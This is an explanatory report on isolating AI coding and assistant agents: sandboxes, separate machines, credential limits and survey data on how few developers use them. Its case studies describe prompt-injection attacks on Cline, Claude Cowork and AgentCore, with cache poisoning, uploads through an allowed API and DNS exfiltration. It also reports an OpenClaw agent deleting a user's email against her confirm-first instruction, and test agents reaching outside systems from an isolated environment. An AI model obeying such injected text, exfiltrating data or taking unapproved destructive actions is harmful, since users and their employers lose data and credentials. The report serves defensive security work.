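The practical case for persistence is strong. Without it, Cloudflare explains, a developer can either leave a sandbox running and pay for idle time, or start again and wait for a long download and installation. In the talk *From fork() to Fleet*, OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj (2026) lists durable storage and a safe place to run code among the things an agent needs. OpenAI's stated reason for buying Ona, a company that hosts development environments, is that it wants Codex to continue work beyond a single session, in environments that keep their tools and context.

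If a machine persists between tasks, an attacker can benefit from one successful injection much later. A malicious script might find nothing valuable on the day it runs, but install a program that starts whenever the machine wakes. If the developer gives the agent a token for a different task the following week, the program can steal it. On a new machine, the attacker would have to fool the agent again while the token was there.

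Checkpoints are a weak defence against this, because a developer who hasn't noticed a hidden program has no reason to restore an earlier checkpoint. Even a developer who became suspicious would have to work out which checkpoint came before the attack. Checkpoints work well against the mistakes of Mackey's careless savant, because a deleted folder or a broken installation is usually obvious.

OpenAI's Agents SDK avoids losing work in a different way. If a container fails, the SDK starts another one and restores the agent's state from its last checkpoint. The new container isn't necessarily clean, because the SDK also restores any files the script changed if the checkpoint includes them.

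Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web offer a better compromise. They start each new task from a stored copy that has the tools installed and was made before any agent ran, and finished work passes between tasks through Git. This provides much of the speed that Mackey and Cloudflare want. The developer loses half-finished experiments, test databases and anything else the agent didn't commit, which matters more for a week-long task than for fixing one failing test.

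Deleting the machine is the better default for a stranger's repository, where an attacker may have written the first file the agent reads. A persistent machine is easier to justify for a long project with trusted contributors, if the developer uses it only for that project and gives it only short-lived credentials.

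## A separate machine for the agent

A developer can also run the agent on a separate computer that holds none of the developer's files or logins, such as a spare one at home or a rented server. This needs no special isolation software. The developer installs the agent on the second machine, connects to it over the network and collects the finished code through Git.

Many people set up a separate machine in 2026 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. OpenClaw is a general assistant that takes requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp. It can manage email and calendars, browse the web, run commands and write code. The United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes a program that stays on and works to a schedule while its user sleeps. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from the Singapore government agency IMDA, lists running tests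 and debugging code among OpenClaw's uses.

### The rush for Mac minis

The usual choice was a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer. It cost from $599, ran without a screen and let people choose what information the agent could see (Eadicicco, 2026, *The hottest Apple product right now isn't what you think*). One app developer ran OpenClaw on three of them: one for his email and to-do list, one for development and one to coordinate the other two. On 30 April, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that interest in agents such as OpenClaw had pushed demand for the Mac mini and Mac Studio beyond Apple's predictions (9to5Mac, 2026, *Apple says supply constraints for Mac mini and Mac Studio to persist*). Apple doesn't publish sales for each product, so the size of the effect is hard to measure.

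Eadicicco also gives privacy as a reason, but that applies only to people who run the model itself on their own computer. According to IMDA, OpenClaw typically relies on an outside model such as Claude or GPT.

### Microsoft's conditions for running OpenClaw

On 19 February 2026, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) told organizations to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". Microsoft considers it unsuitable for an ordinary work or personal computer, and says that most organizations may do best not to deploy it at all. For those that want to try it anyway, Microsoft sets these minimum conditions:

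- Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work, and treat that environment as disposable.
- Create accounts, tokens and sets of data solely for the agent. The accounts should have few privileges and the data should not be sensitive. Assume that an attacker may get the credentials, and replace them regularly.
- Review the agent's saved instructions and memory regularly for unexpected rules or newly trusted sources.
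- Back up the agent's state so that rebuilding is quick.
- Reinstall regularly, and rebuild immediately if the agent behaves strangely.

Microsoft also recommends limiting outbound connections to known destinations and logging what the agent does. It doesn't say how often to reinstall.

Microsoft offers two choices for backups. Copying .openclaw/workspace/ saves the agent's working state without its credentials. Copying the whole .openclaw folder also saves the tokens, which makes restoring easier but is risky if an attacker may already have them. Even the smaller backup needs checking, because restoring it could bring back an instruction an attacker planted before the backup was made.

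Such an instruction can be hard to recognize. IMDA gives an example in which one planted note tells the agent to gather all the data for a financial report in one place, and another tells it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks reasonable alone, but an agent that follows both leaks the data.

Reinstalling also can't undo changes made outside the machine. Microsoft warns that an attacker may keep control through new OAuth consents, which let an app use someone's online account. The service stores these consents, so wiping the computer doesn't remove them. The owner has to revoke them at the service, along with any token the script may have copied.

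NVIDIA also recommends a clean PC or isolated virtual machine, with minimally permissioned test accounts in place of real ones. IMDA agrees, though it drew partly on Microsoft's experience. IMDA goes further on credentials, recommending a credential proxy even for accounts that belong only to the agent.

### How much applies to coding agents

OpenClaw is riskier than a typical coding agent. It may read messages from other people all day, and it keeps a long-term memory. It can also install skills from a public registry, where the security company Koi had found 824 malicious ones by mid-February, according to IMDA. The program was also immature, with more than 400 recorded security flaws by late April.

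Claude Code working on a single repository is less exposed to this, but it shares the weakness behind Microsoft's advice. In both programs, text from a stranger can become a command that runs with the user's permissions. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that commands run without approval prompts by default. Many developers use coding agents the same way once they have isolated them. OpenClaw's developers tell users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage. They don't treat a prompt injection as a security flaw unless it also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox.

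The advice about machines and accounts therefore applies almost unchanged. Rebuilding should be easier for a coding agent, because Git already holds the finished work. The advice to use only non-sensitive data is harder to follow, because the agent may have to read an employer's private source code. A developer can come close to following it by giving the agent one repository at a time and testing with invented customer records.

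### What separate hardware adds

A microVM on a laptop has its own kernel, but it still relies on the laptop's hypervisor and processor to isolate it from the developer's work. A second computer shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with that work. If the script from the poisoned README took full control of a Mac mini, it would still have to cross a network to reach the laptop. Separate hardware also removes the connections that Docker Sandboxes keeps between the agent and the laptop, such as the clipboard and the shared project folder. A rented server is usually a virtual machine on the provider's hardware, so it separates the agent from the laptop as much as a rented microVM does.

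For most developers, a separate machine is only a small improvement over a microVM, because flaws that let an attacker escape a hypervisor are rare. Microsoft accepts either a dedicated virtual machine or a separate device. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw without getting hacked* also accepts either, but rejects Docker containers as too weak. IMDA warns that even virtual machines may not be enough without additional safeguards, but its reason, a shared host kernel, applies only to containers.

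A new Mac mini also lacks the egress allowlist and credential proxy that Docker's product includes, so the script could upload the source code to any server. If the script gained administrator rights, it could change a firewall on the Mac mini, just as it could change one inside Trail of Bits' container. IMDA therefore recommends keeping network limits, logging and the means of stopping the agent on a system that the agent can't change. At home, the developer could set the limits on the router, or run the agent in a microVM on the Mac mini. IMDA also suggests testing the limits by attempting something forbidden.

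### Other devices on the network

A spare computer usually joins the same network as the developer's laptop, so the script could search that network for shared folders, a backup drive or a test database with no password. In *You want to try OpenClaw*, Vaughn recommends putting the agent's machine on a separate network, with a VLAN if the user knows how to set one up. A VLAN divides one physical network into several that behave like separate networks. DefectDojo suggests a guest network, which is easier to set up and available on many home routers.

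A rented server can't reach devices in the developer's home unless someone connects them, but it may be open to strangers on the internet. An ordinary OpenClaw installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but OpenClaw's *Security* says the project's container images listen on an exposed address by default and need authentication. Someone who moves OpenClaw from a Mac mini to a container on a rented server should therefore check who can connect to it.

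OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents being tested at the company reached outside systems from an environment meant to be isolated. A separate machine's isolation therefore depends on its network controls.

The developer may also connect the two machines on purpose. OpenClaw can pair with other devices and run commands on them. If someone pairs a laptop so that the agent can fetch files from it, injected instructions can make the agent run other commands there, by default without an approval prompt on either machine. A developer who uses a coding agent can create a similar risk by keeping an SSH key for the laptop on the Mac mini, which would let the script log in to the laptop. If the developer connects to the Mac mini with SSH agent forwarding, the script could also sign in to other servers as the developer until that connection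 closes.

### When the agent has its owner's accounts

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, gave OpenClaw access to her real email inbox. It had worked well on a small test inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the agent began deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, the agent lost that instruction during compaction, when it condensed a long conversation to save space.

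OpenClaw was running on a separate machine, a Mac mini, but this didn't protect Yue's inbox, because the agent had permission to change it. Nobody had attacked the agent, but an attacker could have used the same access by injecting an instruction. The separate machine also made the agent harder to stop, because Yue couldn't do so from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

For agents that a company's staff share, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine, browser profile and accounts. It warns against signing in to a personal Apple or Google account or a password manager on that machine. This is good advice for a coding agent too, because signing in to a personal account can copy saved passwords and documents to the new computer, where the script can look for them.

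### The poisoned repository with the usual accounts

Suppose a developer buys a Mac mini for Claude Code and sets it up like any other new computer. She signs in to GitHub's command-line tool, her employer's cloud service and her email. Then she turns off permission prompts and asks Claude to fix the failing test in the stranger's repository.

The script from the README finds none of the files on her laptop. But when she signed in, the Mac mini saved a cloud key in its home directory, along with a GitHub token that works for every repository she can write to. The script uploads both. The attacker can now copy her employer's private code, push changes to it and use the company's cloud storage without accessing the Mac mini again. If the script can also take over the browser's email session, the attacker may be able to reset her passwords for other services.

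She notices something odd that evening and wipes the Mac mini. This removes the script, but the stolen credentials keep working until they expire or she revokes them. The attack did not require a flaw in the kernel or a hypervisor.

### The same repository with a limited account

Now suppose she creates a new GitHub account for the agent before starting. The account can write only to her copy of the stranger's project, and the token on the Mac mini works only for that repository. Claude has its own key for the model, with a spending limit. The machine has no other logins.

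The same script runs on the same hardware with the same open network. It can upload the project, which is already public, and steal a token that lets the attacker change her copy of it. It can also run up charges on the model key, up to its limit. It can't reach her employer's repositories, cloud storage or email, because the machine has no credentials for them. She can delete the token and the copied repository and start again.

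If the agent were working on her employer's code and found the same instructions in a dependency, the limited account would protect less. The script could upload the project's private code and push changes to its repository. A rule that someone else must approve changes to the main branch would keep the script's changes out of the released software. But a push to another branch might still start a build on the team's build server, which may hold a publishing token. The script still couldn't reach the employer's other projects.

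Limiting the accounts therefore protects her more than using a separate computer, so she should limit them if she can make only one change. With the limited account, she could run the agent in an ordinary dev container on her laptop, and the script could reach her other files only through a kernel flaw or planted code that she later ran outside the container. If she instead used her usual accounts on a separate computer, the script would only have to read the credentials she left there.

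Even with the new account and the second machine, a malicious line in a test or build script can come back through Git with the fix, as it can with Docker's clone mode. She should therefore run the tests on the Mac mini and read the changes before she runs anything on her laptop.

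## Attacks that succeeded without leaving the isolated environment

Three real cases from 2026 resemble the hypothetical developer who signs in to her usual accounts on a spare Mac mini. They involved the coding agent Cline, Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork, and an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool for running code that agents write. In each, an attacker or researcher obtained tokens or files without breaking out of a machine meant to contain the agent's commands.

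### Cline's release tokens

Cline is open-source software that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line tool. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude on the project's GitHub page to respond to new issues. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands.

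The agent ran in what looks like a sensible sandbox, a temporary machine in GitHub Actions, which is a service that runs a project's automated jobs. It could read the repository and write on issues, but it couldn't push code. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness, reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only valuable secret directly exposed to the agent was an Anthropic API key.

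However, the machine shared a cache with Cline's other jobs. GitHub Actions keeps downloaded dependencies in this cache so that jobs don't have to fetch them each time. One job that used the cache published a test version of Cline each night and held the tokens for releasing software on npm and two editor extension stores. Code running in the issue job could put altered dependencies into the cache, and the nightly job would later run them with access to the tokens. Khan tried the injection on his own copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code every time.

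Anyone with the nightly tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, because the extension stores tie a token to a publisher and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and got no answer. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan they had valid credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, an unknown person used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced it about eight hours later.

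The evidence that the thief used a prompt injection is strong but circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from Cline's real repository that contained an injection much like Khan's. An unknown user opened the issue in late January, nearly two weeks before Khan published, and probably copied the injection from a test repository that Khan had left public. Khan also noticed failures in the nightly job a few days later that suggested cache tampering. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the token, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used this route.

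StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the package 14 minutes after its release, and the company recorded about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected is unknown, since build servers also download packages and one person may download the same package several times. Cline says its editor extensions were unaffected and that nobody took any user data.

Researchers disagree about how much the unwanted installation mattered. StepSecurity warns that OpenClaw sets itself up as a background service that survives a restart. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that this installation didn't include that service, and he rated the overall impact as low. The damage was limited mainly because the attacker chose a harmless program. With the same token, the attacker could have sent malware to everyone who installed the package. The attacker could have reached far more people with the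 tokens for the extension stores, which Cline did replace in time, since Cline had recently announced 5 million installs.

The attack began with planted code, one of the five harms. The cache worked like a shared project folder on a laptop, because a job with few permissions could write files that a job with many permissions would trust. The planted code could then read the tokens and send them out, and the attacker misused one of them to publish the package.

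Cline could have prevented this by denying the issue agent a shell or by keeping the cache out of jobs that hold release tokens. Rizwan compares the setup to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since removed the agent and taken the cache out of those jobs. Any future automation of this kind will have read access but will not be able to run commands.

Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. npm now checks that each release request comes from Cline's own GitHub workflow. Removing the cache is the more important fix, because a poisoned release job could still publish a bad package while it was running. But the attacker would no longer have a token that still worked eight days after Cline thought the token had been revoked.

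### Files uploaded through Anthropic's own address

Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine much as a coding agent might. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. On the user's computer, it could access only a folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and an allowlist restricted outbound network connections.

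Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a way to steal a user's files. The researchers gave Cowork a folder of property documents and then uploaded a file containing hidden instructions. Claude followed them and sent a loan estimate, which included partial social security numbers, to an Anthropic account standing in for the attacker's. Cowork never prompted for approval. The main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but PromptArmor also succeeded against the more resistant Opus 4.5 in a separate test.

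The upload went to api.anthropic.com, which Cowork had to allow so that the agent could contact its model. That address also accepts files and stores them in the account that owns the key in the request. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's key. Cowork's proxy let the request through because the destination was on its list of allowed addresses. Anthropic said that the sandbox had worked perfectly but the data was still exfiltrated.

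The attack did harm by sending data out. Claude already had access to the documents because the user had shared them for it to work on. Hiding the user's own key behind a credential proxy wouldn't have stopped the upload, because the attacker had supplied a different key.

Anthropic has now added a check on which account each request uses, which would have stopped the attack. A new proxy inside the virtual machine accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that machine for that session. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

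PromptArmor writes that Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. After PromptArmor's demonstration, Anthropic said it would update Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. InfoQ (2026) described the new proxy in July.

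Pluto Security examined Cowork and found that the new proxy decrypts only traffic to Anthropic's API. Connections to GitHub and to the package registries PyPI and npm pass through unread, so an attacker with an account at one of those services might be able to use that service in the same way. Anthropic's Slack agent, Claude Tag, is stricter. According to derivai's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, the only way out of the agent's virtual machine is a proxy that decrypts and checks every web request, including those to Anthropic.

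Anthropic later moved the agent out of Cowork's virtual machine and left only code execution inside, because Cowork had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The change could also help security, because Anthropic could in principle remove the model's address from the virtual machine's allowlist, as with Willison's external sandboxes.

### Data leaving AgentCore in name lookups

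Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents, has a Code Interpreter that runs the code an agent writes in a Firecracker microVM. AWS originally described Sandbox mode, one of the network settings customers can choose, as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, each found that code in this mode could still look up any domain name on the internet.

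Lookups can leak data because of how the domain name system (DNS) finds addresses. To find the address for a name, a computer queries a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it sends the full name to a server that the domain's owner controls. A program can put stolen data in the name, and the domain's owner will receive it even if the program can't connect to anything else. The reply can also carry data, so an attacker can send commands back. Each lookup holds only a few dozen characters, so copying a large codebase this way would be slow.

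AWS had left lookups on because Sandbox mode lets code use Amazon's storage service, S3, and the code has to look up S3's address.

To show how much this could expose, BeyondTrust filled a test account with invented customer records and keys, then used lookups alone to control a program in the microVM and retrieve the files. The attack didn't require a flaw in Firecracker. BeyondTrust also prepared a spreadsheet with injected instructions to show how an attacker could get an agent to start such a program.

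The program could read the files because AWS customers give the interpreter a role, which is a set of permissions for other AWS services. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every file the customer kept in S3 and every password in the customer's secret store. Unit 42 says that customers may trust the promise of isolation and give an interpreter in Sandbox mode powerful roles that they would never give one with internet access. If so, describing the mode as isolated made the leak more dangerous.

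The harm therefore came from misusing granted access and sending data out. Blocking DNS lookups of external names would have closed the channel, and limiting the role to the files needed for the task would have left little data to send.

AWS took more than seven months to settle on a response. In September 2025, it reproduced the behaviour in BeyondTrust's first report within days. It released a fix on 1 November and then withdrew it. On 23 December, it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead of fixing the behaviour. It said publicly that the service was "operating as expected" and recommended VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in a private network that the customer controls, for anyone who needed complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel in April. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having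 "limited external network access".

Gebala tested the modes in his own account on 26 April (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*). Code in Sandbox mode could no longer look up outside names and could connect only to S3. In VPC mode, outside lookups still worked, although he had given the private network no internet connection. He didn't try to send data through these lookups, but the technique needs nothing else. The lookups stopped when he added a DNS firewall that allows only lookups for approved names.

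AWS had said in its statement that VPC mode lets customers control DNS lookups, but customers have to set up those controls themselves. By late April, customers who had moved to VPC mode for safety without setting up the DNS firewall were more exposed to this leak than those who had stayed in Sandbox mode.

### What an egress allowlist doesn't check

Cowork's egress allowlist failed to stop an attack that used an allowed domain. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything that anyone can do there.

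AWS's repair of Sandbox mode may leave a similar gap. Gebala points out that code in this mode can still reach S3, where an attacker can also have storage. If the interpreter's role allowed it to write to the attacker's storage, injected code could copy the customer's files there. He didn't test this. He suggests narrowing the role, because a network rule that allows S3 would also allow the copying.

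An allowlist also covers only the traffic that its enforcement point inspects. A DNS firewall checks only lookups, so a program that already has a server's numeric address can connect without triggering it. AWS's *Network architecture*, which describes a sample setup for running coding agents in the cloud, lists this as a remaining gap. A firewall that filters numeric addresses but allows every lookup, as the one in Anthropic's dev container does, can let data out through the lookups. Strict isolation requires filtering both lookups and numeric addresses.

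Neither filter checks what a request does once it reaches an allowed site. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* recommends a proxy that reads the requests. Formal sells network security software, but the Cowork case supports its point. But whoever writes the proxy's rules has to know each service well enough to tell a harmless request from a harmful one. Anthropic could write such a rule for its own API because it runs the service. A small team would struggle to do the same for GitHub, npm and a cloud provider, so it would probably do better with a shorter list of allowed sites, or with no network access while the agent works.

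An allowlist on the nightly job would have only partly protected Cline. It might have kept the tokens from reaching the attacker's server. But the job had to publish packages, so the list would have had to include npm, and the planted code could have published a malicious version from inside the job.

### Why a stronger wall wouldn't have stopped these attacks

Stronger isolation would have changed very little in these cases. If Cline's issue agent had run on its own physical computer, it would still have shared a cache with the release job. If the Cowork user had given the agent its own Mac mini and copied the property documents to it, Claude could have uploaded them from there. AgentCore already used Firecracker, which provides about the strongest isolation available on rented machines.

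All three attackers, real or simulated, could reach something worth stealing, had permission to use it and had a way to send it out. Stronger isolation stops code from reaching anything outside its environment, but these attackers already had access to what they wanted. In Cline's case, the tokens were on a different machine, but the cache provided an authorized route to them.

Anthropic writes that in its own products, the hypervisor and other established isolation tools have held up, while the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. A vendor's account of its own record deserves some caution, but the other two cases are consistent with it. The isolation barriers held in those cases too, and the weak points were a shared cache, an overly broad role and a DNS setting that someone had configured around them.

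Isolation can also make this kind of theft harder to notice. Many companies run security software on staff computers to detect suspicious programs. Anthropic says such software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and that the event logs Anthropic offers instead are not the same as live monitoring. The logs may not help much, because an upload to an allowed service looks like any other successful request.

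### What the isolation did protect

The isolation still limited the damage. The attacker who manipulated Cline's issue agent got no access to the maintainers' laptops and couldn't push changes to Cline's source code. In PromptArmor's demonstration, only the files in the folder the user had shared were at risk, not the whole home directory. BeyondTrust could read only the customer data that the role allowed. Neither BeyondTrust nor Unit 42 reported reaching another customer's microVM.

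In a February 2026 exercise, a member of Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's defences by attacking them, persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code on an ordinary computer. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the AWS credentials in the home directory and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have helped. Cowork's virtual machine would not have contained the credentials file.

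Strict limits are also easier to impose on an environment with a single purpose. Gebala's firewall answered lookups only for Amazon's domains, a rule that would cut off email and most of the web on a developer's laptop. Cline could remove its issue agent within half an hour because nobody depended on that machine for other work. Cowork's virtual machine gets a single-session token with few permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without signing the user out.

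Codex's built-in sandbox can also restrict network access for the agent's commands alone, but those commands can still read the laptop's files. An isolated environment can start with only the secrets the task needs, and even those can be removed before the agent starts, as in Codex cloud.

These advantages depend on somebody using them. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks, and AWS first chose to reword its documentation. Customers can't patch a managed service like AgentCore themselves, as Unit 42 points out, but they can choose what the agent is allowed to access. If a customer had replaced the toolkit's default role with one that could read only a single folder, the DNS leak would have remained, but an attacker could have used it to take only that folder's contents.

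## Why heavier isolation is still uncommon

Most people who use coding agents probably run them directly on their own computers, with no container, virtual machine or second computer. The most direct evidence is a small survey that Prasakis ran before he built SideKernel, his virtual-machine sandbox for Macs. He also asked people why they go without isolation.

### How many developers isolate their agents

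Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2 per cent) currently used an isolation environment for their agents, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one.

The share among developers in general is probably lower. Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, more than in any other role. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Prasakis calls the study informal and expects real-world use to be well below 38 per cent.

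The questionnaire doesn't appear to count built-in sandboxes as isolation, because it lists the agent's own sandboxing being sufficient as a reason for never using isolation. A developer who relies on Codex's default sandbox would therefore be among the 35. But the survey counts nono, which relies on the host's kernel much as the built-in sandboxes do. Seven of the 26 current users run nono. If they use nothing else, only 19 of the 68 agent users (28 per cent) use anything heavier.

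Other answers from current users included Docker Sandboxes (12), a full virtual machine (9) and a separate computer (2). Ordinary dev containers don't appear in the published results, although Prasakis left out some answers that only one person gave. Users who run Claude Code in a plain Docker container may have ticked "Docker Sandboxes" as the nearest match, so the survey may overstate how many people use microVMs.

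Larger surveys show how quickly agent use is growing. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59 per cent of respondents use agents at work, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) covers 554 people who already use agents, mostly in the United States. About 81 per cent use agents at least daily, up from 47 per cent a year before. Temporal doesn't report how many isolate their agents, but if agent use has grown this fast, many users are new to it and have had little time to think about where an agent should run.

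### Why some developers have never tried it

Prasakis asked the 35 people who had never used isolation for their reasons, and let them choose more than one:

| Reason | People |
| :- | :- |
| I have never considered it | 21 |
| I am not aware of any good options | 11 |
| The security benefit does not seem worth the effort for my use case | 9 |
| The built-in sandboxing in my coding agent is sufficient | 7 |
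| I looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Only four respondents had looked into isolation and been put off by the difficulty, while 21 had never thought about using it. This is a problem for Prasakis's approach, which is to get more people to use sandboxes by making them more convenient. A better sandbox won't attract those 21 people unless someone tells them about it or it comes with their agent. The respondents were unusually technical, so the share who have never considered isolation is probably higher among developers in general.

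In a survey by Docker (2025), 92 per cent of respondents in the IT industry used containers, but only 30 per cent of those in other industries did. Unfamiliarity with the technology is therefore unlikely to explain why heavier isolation is uncommon. Many developers know how to use a container but haven't thought to run the agent on their laptop in one. They can install an agent and start work in an ordinary terminal without deciding where it should run.

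The nine who thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort may be right about their own situations. A hobbyist with one public project and no cloud keys on her laptop has little for an injected agent to steal, but the judgement is harder to defend for someone whose home directory holds an employer's credentials. Isolation takes the developer effort every day, while an attack may never happen, and if one does, other people may suffer much of the harm. The poisoned Cline release, for example, went to people who had no say in how Cline's maintainers had set up their agent.

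Seven people considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient. But 59 of the 68 agent users ran Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and only 26 ran Codex. Prasakis doesn't report which agents the seven used, so some may be relying on a sandbox they never turned on.

The built-in option also reaches far more people than any separate product is likely to. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s secret weapon underneath Codex* puts Codex at 10 million monthly users. Those who run it locally with the default permissions get some protection without doing anything, though the figure doesn't show how many users have kept those permissions.

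### Setup, ports and files

Prasakis asked the 33 current and former users what problems they had run into. Eight said they had to set everything up from scratch, including their shell, tools and logins. Eight had trouble with ports and networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Five found installation too hard, another five found it confusing to manage several sandboxes, and only four complained about speed.

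These difficulties come from the separation that makes a sandbox useful. Without a sandbox, a developer who asks an agent to build a web page can open it in her browser at an address on localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. If the page is served from inside a virtual machine, localhost there means the virtual machine, so her browser can't reach the page until something forwards the connection. Similarly, blocking the agent from her home directory protects the cloud key stored there, but it also keeps the agent from opening a screenshot she saved to her desktop.

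Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, an answer the questionnaire offered only to former users. Seven people is too few to generalize from, but their answers suggest that some developers stop using isolation because of many small inconveniences.

The survey also found that eight people had to set everything up again, which supports OpenAI's argument that a laptop is a personal environment that takes work to reproduce in a container. There is less support for OpenAI's related point that some work depends on tools that run only on the host, since only two people said their usual tools didn't work inside the sandbox. However, people who depend on such tools may never have tried a sandbox, and so wouldn't have answered that question. SideKernel itself can't test native Mac apps, because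 its virtual machine runs Linux.

The argument also doesn't apply to everyone. In Docker's 2025 survey, 64 per cent of developers said their main development environment wasn't on their own computer. For these developers, the agent can run where the tools already are.

Hartman (2026) shows how much work isolation can take, even for a motivated developer. He wanted to confine the whole Codex program on his Mac. He first wrote his own rules for sandbox-exec, the program Codex uses to restrict individual commands, but they kept blocking Codex and its libraries from reading the root of the disk and various system settings at startup. He concluded that allowing those reads would expose the whole file system. He gave up on sandbox-exec as too brittle and switched to Apple's container software, for which he had to build an image.

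A container that starts without trouble can still be set up wrongly. Vaughan writes that if Codex can't create its inner sandbox in a container, it falls back to a mode called danger-full-access. A developer might then think she has two layers of protection when she has only the container.

Graham Brooks's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents: Why Isolation Matters* describes dev containers as simple in theory but complex in practice. The developer has to pass in logins safely and limit the network without cutting off the package registries or the model, and the right settings differ between agents, projects and teams. Brooks's open-source tool, devc, offers three ready-made profiles. The strictest has no network, and he recommends it for sensitive code. But devc runs the agent inside the container, so with that profile, Claude Code or Codex couldn't contact a model in the cloud. Most users would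 need the moderate profile and would have to decide what to put on its allowlist.

### What SideKernel's tests measured

Some of these problems have technical solutions, and Prasakis tested how many of those solutions existing products provide. He compared five microVM sandboxes that run on Macs: Docker Sandboxes, the open-source programs Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, and his own. He turned the survey's three most common kinds of complaint into 23 tests, such as whether a sandbox keeps installed packages after a restart. A sandbox passed if it had a built-in way to do the task.

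| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sixth program, VibeBox, met his criteria, but he couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs. Its only contributor had stopped updating it 11 days after first publishing the code. A developer who started with VibeBox might well not try isolation again.

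The tests measure features, not ease of use. The three lower-scoring programs each pass one of the two port tests, even though the developer has to name the ports before the sandbox starts, which is awkward if she doesn't yet know which ones her project will use. Every test also counts equally, so being able to paste an image into Claude adds as much to the score as having an egress allowlist.

Prasakis built and tested SideKernel himself, and he acknowledges the bias this introduces. He fixed the criteria in advance and scored each test only as pass or fail, so that other people could check his results. But he also chose the tests, and several match features he had built into SideKernel.

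At least one of his scoring decisions favoured his competitors. His test for bringing an outside file into a running sandbox doesn't allow commands typed on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM all need such a command, but he marked all three as passing. If he had applied the test as written, Docker Sandboxes would have scored 18 and SideKernel would have led alone.

The seven-point gap between the two leaders and the other programs is more informative than which leader came first. Both leaders come with an agent installed, store its login outside the sandbox and share the current folder without extra commands. SideKernel most closely imitates an ordinary terminal session. It reuses the host's Claude login, copies over the user's skills and plugins, and forwards new ports automatically.

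Some of this convenience weakens the isolation. Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could use automatic port forwarding to offer a harmful service on the host. SideKernel also has a command that runs inside the sandbox and saves changes for all later sandboxes. Prasakis describes an approval step for bringing in outside files and for turning the network back on, but none for saving. If saving needs no approval, the script from the poisoned README could install a malicious program and save it into every sandbox the developer starts afterwards.

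SideKernel's network control is also basic. The user can only leave the network open or block everything except Anthropic's API, so a developer who needs one package registry has to allow access to the whole internet. SideKernel is evidence that a microVM can be convenient, but its safety is less well established because nobody has formally reviewed its security.

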